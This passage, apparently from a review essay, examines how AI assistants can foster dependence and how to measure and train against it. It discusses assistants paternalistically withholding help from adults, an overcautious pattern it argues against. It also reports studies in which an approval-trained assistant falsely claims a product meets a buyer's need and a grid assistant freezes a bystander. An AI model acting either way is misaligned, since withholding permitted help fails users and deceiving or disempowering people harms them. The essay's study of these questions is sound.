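In *The cognitive science of caregiving*, a symposium summary by Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, Max Kleiman-Weiner describes a model that explains why good carers hold back. The carer and the learner are together for a first period, and then the learner has to act alone for a second. The carer tries to make the second period go as well as possible, even if that means leaving some of the learner's present goals unmet. This fits a parent whose child will leave home better than it fits the user with the spreadsheets, who may have an assistant for the rest of her career. The less time she will have to spend without one, the weaker this reason for holding back becomes.

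An assistant that holds back help may also be misjudging the person. In the same summary, Reut Shachnai and Julia Leonard describe data from more than 400 American parents of preschool children. Parents decided whether to take over partly by what they believed the child could do and would gain from trying. Those beliefs were often wrong, and parents stepped in when they didn't need to. If parents misjudge children they see every day, an assistant with one message to go on will misjudge strangers. It could overestimate their abilities, or their interest in a lesson, as easily as underestimate them.

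*SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training AI models from a written specification, includes a principle against this sort of paternalism. It describes withholding help on the assumption that a person can't handle it as "both disrespectful and usually mistaken". The model should point out risks the person may have missed and then respect her choice, because she has to live with the consequences. "Usually mistaken" is a factual claim made without evidence, and it may well be less true of a pupil doing homework than of an adult. The point about consequences doesn't depend on how often the assistant is right.

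Withholding help can also be a form of overprotective assistance. People can choose what to learn and what to leave to others, and they can get better at choosing. An assistant that gives a user only hints, for her own good, makes that choice for her. This may protect her programming skills but give her less practice at making her own decisions.

Disabled users could be among the first to suffer. Suppose the woman with the spreadsheets has a hand injury and asks for a finished script because typing hurts. An assistant that tells her to try the first few lines herself forces her into self-reliance, which Jang and colleagues count as independence without autonomy. She could explain her injury, but other people don't have to disclose an injury to get a script. Kittay describes how people often treat dependent adults as children and then assume that paternalism towards them is appropriate. An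 assistant that takes a tutor's tone with someone who didn't ask to be taught can come across as similarly paternalistic.

Withholding help fails in Ray Bradbury's science fiction story "The Veldt", which Christian discusses. A father removes his son's automatic picture painter so that the boy will learn to paint. The boy resents it and says he only wants to look, listen and smell. Christian takes this as a sign of how far the automated house has enfeebled the family, which seems right, but removing the machine didn't make the boy want to paint.

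AI systems could hold back more gently, but they seldom seem to. *Reflective Computing* (2026) assessed how well twelve AI systems for decision-making and writing support reflection. When these systems slowed people down, they usually imposed the pause, and none earned any credit for inviting people to stop and think. The paper suggests instead letting people choose whether the AI answers before they have formed a view, afterwards or not at all. The twelve systems weren't picked as examples of reflective design, so better ones may exist.

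### Four standards for deciding

The delegator and the protective carer disagree partly about what counts as a good reason to help. There are at least four standards, and they give different results for the woman with the spreadsheets.

| Standard | What the assistant should do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Present request | Give her the script | Ignores a wish to learn that she hasn't mentioned |
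| Stated goal | Nothing to go on until she states one | Goals change and can conflict |
| Endorsement on reflection | Whatever she would approve of if she understood the effect on her skills | The assistant has to guess |
| Outcome | Whatever leaves her better off | Known only later, and people disagree about what "better off" means |

An assistant that simply follows each request respects the user and doesn't have to guess what is good for her, but it doesn't protect a student who asks for answers late at night and regrets it in the exam. A stated goal can help. If the user has said she is learning to program, she has given the assistant permission to hold back, much as a client gives a personal trainer permission to push. But she should be able to suspend that permission. If she later needs a working script for her job, her earlier goal doesn't entitle the assistant to refuse.

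The outcome standard still requires someone to choose the outcome, though it sounds the most scientific. Baltes and Carstensen point out that the individual, her peers, society or a scientific theory could each define success differently. If researchers measure only what people can do alone, the pianist who accepts help walking to the music room counts as a failure. If they measure satisfaction, they are again relying on something like approval ratings. Outcomes are more useful for judging an assistant's effects on many people than for deciding what to do for one person.

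Dependence is acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. This is the best account because it covers both people who choose to delegate and people who didn't foresee losing a skill. Anthropic's published guidance also uses this standard for reliance on its models. But it is unclear when to ask for the endorsement. A student may not be able to imagine the loss in advance. If she is asked two years later, she may approve because she can no longer picture working any other way, or because admitting regret would be painful. Her approval is more convincing if she gives it both times and has tried the task alone shortly before the second.

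An assistant can't run this inquiry for every request, so it needs a simpler rule. If an adult's request harms nobody, the assistant should follow it unless it conflicts with a goal she has stated, and should ask her when the answer would probably change what it does. Developers still influence the result by choosing the default for users who say nothing, and most users will probably never change it. Developers can later judge the default by reflective endorsement, asking a sample of users whether they are content with what they can and can't do.

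The user's endorsement isn't always enough to make dependence acceptable. A doctor may be happy to lose some of her skill at spotting adenomas, but her patients bear the risk when the AI is switched off, so hospitals have a say in which skills she keeps. Parents and teachers rightly decide some things for children, though a 16-year-old should have more say than a six-year-old. For people like Sesha, who can't weigh such choices, Kittay recommends "cooperative, respectful, attentive relations" as an alternative to paternalism. Such relations require someone who knows the person well enough to notice what she enjoys and resists, and an assistant meeting her for the first time in a chat is badly placed to do that.

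## How can induced dependence be measured?

People like the woman with the spreadsheets, and developers choosing defaults for them, can judge whether dependence is acceptable only if they know how much of it there is. Calling dependence "induced" implies that earlier help caused it, so researchers have to estimate both how much help a person needs now and how much she would have needed without that earlier help.

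Four kinds of measure bear on this, but only the withdrawal test is designed to compare what people can do alone.

| Measure | What researchers observe | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal test | What people can do without the help, compared with people who never had it | The effects of years of use, and whether people mind |
| Scoring assistants | How much an assistant takes over in set conversations | Whether anyone loses ability |
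| Transcripts of real use | Who does the work in actual conversations | What users could do alone, and what they do outside the chat |
| Self-reports and incident records | How dependent people feel, and which harms become public | What people can do, and how common the problem is |

### Designing a withdrawal test

Suppose researchers want to know whether a coding assistant makes beginners dependent. They could run the test like this:

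1. Give everyone a pretest without help, and use only this to decide whom to exclude.
2. Let everyone do a few tasks with the assistant available, and count how often they ask for help.
3. Randomly assign people to practise with full answers, with hints or with no AI.
4. Have all three groups practise for the same length of time.
5. Remove the help and test everyone on new problems.
6. Test them again several weeks later.
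7. Give the assistant back to everyone and count requests again.

The pretest comes before random assignment so that the AI can't affect who stays in the study, as it did in Liu and colleagues' first fraction experiment. It also reduces the number of people needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ between two groups, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2\,(1 - r^2)}{\delta^2}$$

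people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the final scores and $r$ is their correlation with the pretest. Suppose the standard deviation is 30 percentage points and the true loss is 6. Without a pretest, each group needs 400 people. With a pretest that correlates 0.7 with the final score, it needs about 200. A loss half as large would require four times as many people in either case.

Equal practice time matters because people with AI often finish sooner. If everyone does the same 12 problems, the AI group may learn less because it spent less time practising. But pupils usually stop when their homework is done, so a school might care more about what they learn per assignment than per hour. A large study could measure both by having some people practise for a fixed time and others complete a fixed set of problems.

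The delayed test helps separate reduced persistence from missed learning, because persistence may recover overnight. Paying people for correct answers would also help by giving them a reason not to give up. Because taking a test is also practice, some participants should take only the later one. Researchers should also ask what participants did between the tests, because some in the group without AI may well have used a chatbot at home.

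The type of test matters too. *RelianceScope* (2026) gave students ten multiple-choice questions before and after they used a chatbot while coding. Such questions are easy to mark, but a student may recognise correct code without being able to write it.

Returning the help shows whether people have come to need it more. The figures below are invented.

| Practice | Success alone | Success with help returned | Gain from help | Tasks on which people asked for help, start and end |
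|---|---|---|---|---|
| With full answers | 60% | 90% | 30 points | 4 in 10, 7 in 10 |
| Without AI | 75% | 90% | 15 points | 4 in 10, 4 in 10 |

In this example, practising with full answers has doubled the gain from help, and people also ask for help more often. Either change can happen without the other. If people asked more often but did just as well alone, they would have lost confidence or formed a habit of asking, without losing any skill. People who did worse alone but asked no more often might not have noticed the loss.

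Even a good withdrawal test has limits. Few employers would let researchers take a tool away from randomly chosen programmers for a year, so most tests will last only weeks. The test also can't measure whether people mind depending on the assistant. By the end of a long study, the developer will probably have replaced the assistant being tested.

### Scoring what assistants write

Scoring a new assistant is much faster than running a long trial. The Cognitive Atrophy Bench scores assistants on how they give emotional support. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) defines "cognitive atrophy" as a pattern of replies that may shift coping, interpretation and decisions from the user to the AI.

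The researchers collected 1,576 real counselling conversations and had five language models write 42,230 replies to the clients' messages. Clinical experts defined 20 attributes to score. Five describe the client's message, ten describe the reply, and five are yes-or-no warning flags. For example, reviewers rated whether a reply rushed to fix the problem and whether its questions were open or closed. The researchers kept the ratings of six reviewers, who agreed with the experts 78.8% of the time. These six made 5,324 judgements, enough to cover only a small part of the replies.

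The benchmark's risk index runs from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean that the model takes over more of the client's thinking. The index averages four scores, for dependency-inducing patterns, empathy, response style and warning flags. The five models scored between 0.52 and 0.61 on single messages and between 0.48 and 0.57 in longer conversations. On single messages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had component scores of 0.80, 0.43, 0.27 and 0.58, which average 0.52. The score for dependency-inducing patterns, 0.80, is the closest to a measure of overprotective assistance, so the average understates that problem.

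The models adapted well to signs of danger in a client's message but much less to whether the client wanted a solution. On single messages, they scored 0.79 to 0.97 for rushing to fix the problem, so they probably offered solutions to many clients who hadn't asked for any.

*When AI helps too much* (Badawi and Dolatabadi, 2026), a summary for general readers, reports that all five models became increasingly directive in longer conversations. The detailed results, from 72 conversations of ten turns each, are less uniform. All five models moved towards closed questions, by 0.20 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini and Qwen became more directive, but Qwen also made fewer recommendations. Llama changed little on most of the measures plotted.

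The clients in these transcripts were talking to human counsellors, so a model's reply could not influence what the client said next. Counselling sessions may also move naturally from exploring a problem to planning what to do, where direct advice is more appropriate. Scoring the counsellors' own replies turn by turn would show whether they became more directive too.

*HumanAgencyBench* includes a test closer to the case of the student with the coding exercises. In each of 500 examples, a simulated user asks for guidance on a topic, usually for a course, and tells the assistant not to state the answer directly. An AI judge starts from ten points and deducts seven if the assistant gives a final answer, five if it gives a method that requires no thought from the user, and four if it doesn't ask guiding questions.

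The average score across 25 models was 33.5%. Claude 4.1 Opus did best at 62.0%, while GPT-5 scored 42.9%. A typical reply explained the topic in detail and then gave the answer anyway. That is a clear failure, because the user had said what kind of help she wanted. But the test does not cover the harder case of a student who asks for the answer and never mentions that she wants to learn.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) adapted 26 benchmarks, including *HumanAgencyBench*, into conversations of up to six turns with simulated users, and tested ten newer models. On the criteria adapted from *HumanAgencyBench*, the models showed the desired behaviour in 72.7% of conversations and avoided the undesired behaviour in 45.8%. The tests and scoring differ from those in the original *HumanAgencyBench*, so these figures don't show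 that assistants have improved.

The models did much worse on learning. Across all the benchmarks, they showed behaviour that supports learning in 45.9% of the relevant conversations and avoided behaviour that undermines it in only 16.3%. When the simulated user was a teenager, the models were 26.7 percentage points less likely to suggest small steps for the user to try alone.

The 16.3% figure is low partly because the simulated users were so insistent. Experts who checked a sample of conversations judged that the user put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 70.9% of them. In one conversation, a student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline. The model first asked for the student's ideas, but when pressed it wrote the whole essay. An ordinary user might have accepted the first reply. And if an adult keeps asking for finished work, it may be right to provide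 it.

These benchmarks measure the assistant's behaviour, so any harm to users must be inferred. Badawi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure cognitive change or harm. Researchers could test the inference by randomly assigning learners to assistants with high or low scores, then running a withdrawal test to see whether the scores predict who loses ability. Bastani and colleagues' trial in Turkey came close, but it compared only two chatbots, which a benchmark could rank correctly by luck. For now, benchmark scores are most useful as an early warning, for example if a new version of an assistant gives away more answers than the last.

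### Coding transcripts like morning care

Researchers could study transcripts of assistants' conversations with real users much as Barton and colleagues studied morning care. They would code each user turn as an attempt, such as a draft or a partial solution, or as a request for the answer, and each reply as taking over or as prompting the user to continue. They would then compare how often replies take over after an attempt with how often they take over overall.

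The following figures are invented, for two assistants that each reply to 500 messages.

| Assistant | Takes over after an attempt | Takes over after a request for the answer | Takes over overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 200 (30%) | 290 of 300 (97%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| B | 140 of 200 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |

Both assistants take over in 70% of their replies. Assistant A does so mainly when people ask for the answer. Assistant B does so equally often whether or not the person has already started, like an aide who is just as likely to wash a resident's face after she has begun washing it herself. Counting completed answers would miss this difference.

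No published study appears to have made this proposed comparison. The closest is *Unpacking Vibe Coding* (Rinja, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), which labelled 19,418 messages between 110 students and a chatbot on a university AI course. The labellers agreed closely on both the students' messages and the chatbot's replies, which suggests that the method is practical. A little over half of the replies contained a ready-made solution.

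Rinja and colleagues found that students with the lowest grades were more likely to delegate a task to a chatbot, receive a solution and delegate again. This loop made up 10.7% of their three-message sequences, compared with 8.8% for students with the highest grades. But across all students, neither the type of request nor the chatbot's role significantly predicted grades. Even the lowest quarter averaged 86%, so grades may have varied too little for the study to detect a link.

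Their categories don't separate attempts from requests. They counted pasting in code without a question or an error message as delegating, even if the student had written the code and hoped for comments. *Comparing the Impact of Pedagogy-Informed Custom and General-Purpose GAI Chatbots* (2026) has more suitable codes, which distinguish asking for a solution from presenting one for the chatbot to check. *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026) found that students followed one debugging request with another more often than chance would predict ($z = 6.1$). The proposal would extend that test to the assistant's replies.

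Some attempts to solve a problem happen outside the chat. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), students sent their first message to the chatbot an average of 6.4 minutes after starting work. A bare request for the answer may therefore come from someone who has already tried and failed. *RelianceScope* shows how to record such attempts by saving a copy of the student's code three seconds after each change.

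Researchers could have language models code millions of conversations, as Anthropic did in its disempowerment study, if people checked a sample. As on the nursing-home wards, even accurate coding wouldn't show which replies were overprotective, but linking each transcript to a pretest of the user's skills would help.

Transcripts alone also cannot show that people try less because the assistant takes over. An experiment could test this by randomizing whether the assistant responds to each attempt by finishing the work or offering a hint. If people made fewer attempts after the assistant finished their work than after it offered a hint, that would be direct evidence of the reinforcement that Barton and colleagues could only infer.

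How much people rely on AI during a task only weakly predicts what they learn from it. *Offloading Score* (2026) estimates reliance by comparing people's work with how it might have gone otherwise. The score had a correlation of −0.145 with users' later recall of the system they had worked on. This was stronger than the correlations for the other reliance measures tested, but it accounts for only about 2% of the variation in recall. People who used the AI to learn often relied on it heavily and still understood the system well.

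### Self-reports and incident records

Asking people is the most direct way to find out whether they mind being dependent, but it doesn't reliably show what they can do. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 people in the United States aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week, and 74 said they felt dependent. The researchers recruited partly through a newsletter for interns, so the survey can't show how common this feeling is among young adults.

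Existing dependence scales did not match what these 74 people described. On average, they disagreed with the scales' statements, many of which resemble questions about addiction, such as whether losing access would be unbearable. They described more ordinary habits, such as turning to a chatbot first, using it to save time, and handing learning or decisions over to it. One programmer noticed their coding skills fading as they spent less time writing code and more time reviewing it.

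That programmer may be right, but people can underrate their abilities, as the older drivers who used GPS did, or overrate them, as the Turkish pupils did. Another participant felt almost helpless without a chatbot even though they knew they could learn without one.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about AI use, recommends measuring reliance, trust and dependency separately. An engineer might use an assistant all day, check everything it writes and feel no distress when it is unavailable. A single combined score would hide these differences. Even separate scores wouldn't show whether she could still do the work alone.

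Incident records have a different weakness. They include only harms that somebody noticed and made public. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 incidents from two public databases. They coded 54 as unhealthy emotional or cognitive dependency, which they define as coming to depend on an AI for emotional support, judgement or tasks that people previously managed themselves.

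In 49 of the 54 cases, the AI was acting with little autonomy, and most of these concerned emotional dependence. One involved a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after becoming attached to a companion chatbot. The other five cases involved more autonomous systems. In one, a Tesla driver had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was engaged on his fatal trip. He failed to supervise the system, but this doesn't show that he had become worse at driving.

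The 54 cases are about 8% of the incidents, but they don't show what share of users are dependent. Lost skill is especially unlikely to appear in such records because it seldom causes a single event that anyone could report. For example, newspapers don't cover a student who can no longer write a loop. We would therefore expect few cases of lost skill whether the problem was rare or common.

### Satisfaction and usage

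Satisfaction ratings and usage figures, which developers already collect, may be poor substitutes for slower measures of dependence. Users can't lower their ratings because of a loss they haven't noticed, and in Milton and colleagues' survey, the people who felt dependent also had more favourable views of chatbots. If an assistant did make people dependent, its ratings might therefore stay high or even rise.

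Usage figures are an ambiguous measure of dependence. People may use an assistant more because it has improved, because they have more work, or because they have become less able to work without it. They may use it less because they have learned what they needed, which a good tutor would count as success, or because they have switched to a competitor.

Milton and colleagues found that people who felt dependent on chatbots typically used them several times a day, while the rest used them several times a week. Session length did not clearly separate the two groups, although some US states require companion chatbots to show a warning after three hours of use. Researchers could use frequency of use to decide whom to invite for a withdrawal test, but not as a substitute for the test.

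## How could assistants be trained and designed to keep people capable?

Satisfaction ratings are less informative than withdrawal tests, but they are far easier to train on because they arrive within seconds rather than weeks. To find better rewards, some researchers collect ratings only after the user knows how things turned out, some add the user's later unaided performance to the reward, and some reward the assistant for expanding what the user can bring about. Developers can also change the product instead of the training, or write rules for the assistant to follow.

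### Ratings after the outcome is known

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. If an assistant wrongly tells her that one does, she may rate the assistant well at the end of the chat, but she would rate it badly after unpacking the television. Ordinary approval training uses the rating from the end of the chat. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained assistants on the later rating, known as hindsight feedback.

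The difference between the two ratings is what they depend on:

$$\text{immediate rating} \approx \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)], \qquad \text{hindsight rating} \approx \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

Here $U(s)$ is how well things go for the user if the true situation is $s$. The first expression averages $U(s)$ over her beliefs, $b$, at the end of the conversation, so an assistant can raise it by making her too optimistic. The second averages over $P$, a separate estimate of the facts that nothing in the conversation can change.

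Nobody had to buy a television for the training. It used simulated customers:

1. A language model plays a customer, talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy.
2. A model of the world reveals whether the product met the customer's requirement.
3. The simulated customer compares two such experiences and picks the better one.
4. The assistant trains on these choices, as in ordinary approval training.

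Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of an assistant on 200 real people, who chose products with hidden features and could ask the assistant about them. Participants rated the assistant after deciding and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
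|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Utility was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable model cost $400 scored 0.8.

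The first row is the most worrying for anyone who trains assistants on user approval. People's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost equal, although one chatbot left the average buyer worse off than buying nothing. But both chatbots had learned from simulated customers, so the experiment doesn't show that training on real customers' ratings would have produced an equally misleading assistant.

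Hindsight feedback would be harder to apply to lost skill. Whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about it, so the simulator can work out the outcome without reading the chat. But the chatbot's reply can affect whether a student is able to write a loop next week, so a simulator of learning would have to read the reply and predict its effect. The assistant could then learn to write replies that look educational to the simulator, which would bring back the problem that hindsight was meant to remove.

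Basing the reward on real outcomes would avoid this. A developer could ask some students to try a new problem alone a week after getting help, and use the results to judge that help. This would be slow, and many students would ignore the request, but the reward would at least depend on something the student did.

### Putting learning in the reward

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward of this kind, though over minutes instead of weeks. People read about a fictional person and chose the better of two sets of exercises for them. For example, someone who wanted to become more flexible might do better with pilates and tai chi than with running and rope skipping. For each question, the system chose one of four kinds of help:

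- no help
- an explanation without a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a recommendation with an explanation, shown only if the person asked for it

The reward for each choice was

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\,d$$

where $p$ is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and $d$ is 1 if they later answer a question on the same idea correctly without help. The designer sets $\lambda$. At 0, the system cares only about the present answer, and at 1 only about the later one.

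Buçinca and colleagues first gave 142 people help chosen largely at random and recorded what happened. They used these records to train a system to choose which help to give in each of 64 situations. Each situation combined the idea in question, whether the AI's advice was right, how well the person had done so far, and how much the person liked effortful thinking (their "need for cognition"). The researchers then compared a version trained for accuracy with one trained for learning.

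In the first experiment, with 316 people, those with a low need for cognition did better on the final unaided questions if they had used the learning version rather than the accuracy version (p = 0.02). Among people with a high need for cognition, the learning version made no detectable difference to learning, and they gave fewer correct answers while they had its help. Neither group learned detectably more from the learning version than from a simple system that always gave a recommendation and an explanation. In a second experiment, with 964 people, the learning version did not beat the accuracy version on learning for either group.

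So rewarding learning did not reliably produce it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the signal was weak and that none of the four kinds of help reliably teaches people much. The signal was certainly weak, because each test in the training data had only one question on each idea. Someone who had learned an idea well enough to answer 80% of such questions would still get that one wrong a fifth of the time, and the system would count the help as having failed.

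Another flaw in the system's record of what people knew was that it used their accuracy on all earlier questions about an idea, including those they had help with. Someone who simply copied correct recommendations would have looked knowledgeable. A tutor that used such a record to decide when to reduce help could reduce it for people who hadn't learned the idea.

The comparison may also have favoured accuracy. The system had definite information in advance about whether the AI's advice was right, so the accuracy version could learn to withhold bad advice. A real assistant rarely has this information.

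### Rewarding what the user can bring about

Empowerment objectives avoid both ratings and tests. In this technical sense, empowerment measures how much a person's actions influence what happens next:

$$E = I(A;\,S)$$

$A$ is what the person does, $S$ is the state of the world some steps later, and $I$ is the mutual information between them, which is how much knowing one tells you about the other. Suppose a person picks one of four corridors at random. If each leads to a different room, her choice determines where she ends up, and her empowerment is 2 bits. If someone rearranges the doors so that all four lead to the same room, her empowerment falls to 0, even if she likes that room. An assistant that maximises her empowerment doesn't need to know which room she wants.

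Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a coding assistant that suggests text as a programmer types. Their reasoning is that a programmer makes few real choices when writing predictable code, so the assistant should write that part and stop where the program could go in several directions. They trained it on the longest continuation that a language model considered likely enough:

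$$i^* = \max\{\,i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\text{next } i \text{ tokens}) < \eta\,\}$$

A token is a short piece of text, $\hat{\pi}$ is the probability that the model assigns to the continuation, and $\eta$ is a threshold. With $\eta = 0.32$, the continuation must have a probability above about 0.8. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.6, the combined probability is 0.86 for the first three and 0.51 for all four, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

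In simulations, another language model playing the programmer solved nearly three times as many difficult problems with the empowerment assistant as with one that had learned to suggest continuations in a more ordinary way. Eighteen people then tried a Python problem alone for 25 minutes and for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, the empowerment assistant and an untrained model that could suggest up to 20 tokens at a time, without knowing which was which. Fourteen of the 18 said they would rather use the empowerment assistant, although it offered only about a third as much text. Participants accepted 8% of its suggestions, compared with 6% of the untrained model's.

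The version people used was less restrained than the main simulated one. By the same formula, its threshold of 4 allows continuations with a probability as low as about 6%. The study therefore provides little evidence of how people would like an assistant that stopped as early as the main simulated one.

More importantly, nobody tested what the programmers could do alone afterwards, and this objective may not protect beginners. Code that a language model can easily predict can still be new to a student. The assistant could complete her first loop with near certainty, for example, and so write it for her when she was trying to learn to write it herself.

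One of the measures used in the simulations also counts practice as a cost. It scores a correct program as

$$0.999^{\,0.1 \times \text{tokens read} \;+\; 0.5 \times \text{tokens written}}$$

and an incorrect one as 0. Someone who reads 200 tokens of suggestions and writes 400 herself scores 0.80, while someone who reads 200 and writes only 100 scores 0.93. That makes sense for a professional with a deadline. For a learner, the extra 300 tokens may have been the point of the exercise.

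These objectives reward what the person can do with the assistant present. To protect unassisted performance, researchers would need to measure empowerment after taking the assistant away, much as in Kleiman-Weiner's model of a carer who prepares a learner to act alone.

### Empowering one person at another's expense

An assistant that widens one person's choices can also narrow someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated five-by-five grid containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The researchers trained the assistant only to help the user, and checked whether the bystander had less influence over later events than with an assistant that acted at random.

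They generated 100 layouts for each level of ability and compared an assistant rewarded for the user's empowerment with one that inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | User's empowerment | User's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
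| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant pushed a box towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. When the version that inferred goals could freeze the bystander, it did so repeatedly. Yang and colleagues think it treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way. The empowerment version gained less from freezing the bystander, because its calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

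Some of the harm came from inaction. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant never moved the box blocking the way out. This counts as a loss because the baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander might have lost nothing, so the percentages depend partly on the baseline.

Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective left the bystander better off in 52% of the 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. It is also unclear how much weight to give each person, and an assistant would have to know a good deal about everyone nearby.

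A box in a grid is very different from a lost skill, but helping one person could easily deprive another of practice. Suppose a senior programmer's assistant fixes every small bug as soon as it appears. She gets more done, but the junior programmers who used to learn by fixing those bugs no longer can. A withdrawal test on the senior programmer would miss this. Care raises a similar problem, because relatives and paid carers often share a home with the person who needs help. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), a conference abstract on the same line of work, gives this as a reason to look beyond a single user.

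### What has been tried with real people

None of these studies trained a language model to improve what people can do alone and then tested whether it had.

| Method | Trained a language model? | Tried with real people? | Tested them without help afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight ratings | Yes | 200 people choosing products | No |
| Learning in the reward | No, a system chose among four kinds of prepared help | 316 and 964 people choosing exercises | Yes |
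| Empowerment in coding | Yes | 18 people writing Python | No |
| Empowerment with a bystander | No | No, only in simulated grids | No |

*The Assistance Dilemma* showed that developers can train a language model to give away fewer answers by penalizing too much help. It is harder to find a reward that leads the model to hold back when that would help the person learn.

### Hints, fading help and study modes

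Product designers can ask for restraint directly. An instruction to give hints before answers takes an afternoon to write, and the tutor version in Bastani and colleagues' trial avoided most of the harm that ordinary ChatGPT-style help caused. The same method can make help fade. A student learning about loops might go through these stages:

1. The assistant explains a complete loop line by line.
2. It gives her a similar loop with one line missing.
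3. It gives her only the task, and a hint if she gets stuck.
4. It gives her a new task and doesn't comment until she has finished.

She should move on when she can do a step alone, and go back if she can't. This suits a beginner better than giving only hints, because the first stage is a full answer. But the assistant has to remember her between conversations, and it needs some work that it knows she did without help. As Buçinca and colleagues' system shows, a record that mixes assisted and unassisted answers isn't good enough.

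OpenAI's study mode, Anthropic's learning mode and Google's Guided Learning all came out in 2025. They ask questions and take the student through a problem in steps, where the ordinary assistant would usually just solve it. Trials of specially designed tutors provide some indirect support for these modes, but in the Turkish trial, researchers assigned each pupil a chatbot. A student at home can switch off a study mode, or open an ordinary chat in another tab, when the questions become annoying.

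Students who switch off a study mode may well be the ones who would otherwise have copied the answers. Suppose the mode keeps such a student from losing 10 points on a later test, but only three in ten of these students leave it on. The average benefit across all of them is then 3 points. Comparing students who used the mode with students who didn't would also be misleading, since those who used it were probably already more eager to learn.

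Small obstacles to getting answers might do more to keep people capable than an optional mode. In Buçinca and colleagues' first set of data, people with a low need for cognition seldom asked for the AI's advice when they had to request it. In the logic-puzzle experiment described earlier, people also asked for help less often when requests cost them more. An assistant could therefore give a hint first and put the full solution behind a button. This is less restrictive than refusing, since anyone could still get the solution. It may not work for a student with an essay due at midnight, because she has a much stronger reason to click than someone choosing exercises for a fictional person.

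Assistants could also let people commit in advance to limits on the help they get. At the start of term, when no deadline is near, a student could choose to get hints instead of answers for the whole term, with a ten-minute delay before any later change to the setting takes effect. Schools could make hints the default on their own accounts. A determined student could still use a different chatbot, but under either measure she would have to make a deliberate decision to copy.

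### Questions, prompts to stop and quotas

Chalkidis and Søgaard propose "critical AI feedback", in which the assistant occasionally asks the user to think, check or choose. They tried it by instructing DeepSeek V3.2 to balance the user's request against protecting the user's cognitive abilities. When asked for a recipe, the model normally wrote a long answer. With the instruction, it first asked questions that might prompt the user to check what was in the fridge.

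This demonstration used three invented examples and no users, and it shows how easily asking users a question can be mistaken for giving them practice. An assistant that asks what is in the fridge can suggest a better recipe, but the user doesn't learn to cook by answering. A question builds a skill only if the person has to use that skill to answer it, for example by working out what could replace the missing eggs. Chalkidis and Søgaard make a similar complaint about the offers of further help that many assistants now add to the end of their replies. They think these offers serve mainly to prolong the conversation.

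Chalkidis and Søgaard also want assistants to encourage people to stop. The assistant could simply suggest a break after a set time or when it detects over-reliance. But they expect people with an addiction to ignore such suggestions, as smokers ignore warnings on cigarette packets, and conclude that enforced limits are probably necessary. The technology for this already exists, since free plans commonly cut people off after a certain amount of use. They also point out that Anthropic lets some models end a conversation to protect the model's own possible welfare, while users have no comparable protection.

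Time limits may make sense for someone who can't stop talking to a companion chatbot, but they are badly suited to preventing lost skill, because heavy use is not the same as dependence. A daily quota would interrupt an engineer who checks everything the assistant writes, and might never affect a student who relies on it but asks only one question a week. A quota could even do harm, because a student with five requests a day would sensibly save them for the five hardest exercises, which may be the ones that would have taught her most.

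A quota on finished solutions would be better targeted, because people could still ask freely for explanations. But the assistant would need to know whether someone is doing an exercise or a job, and it often can't tell.

Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that all these measures still need testing. They see no clear commercial reason for companies to adopt them, because shorter and less frequent conversations mean less revenue. They therefore call for public information campaigns and regulation. The only legislation they found that directly addresses deskilling or addiction is Chinese, and includes time limits and reminders of reality. It covers "human-like interactive" services, so it may not apply to coding assistants.

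### What the developers' rules ask for

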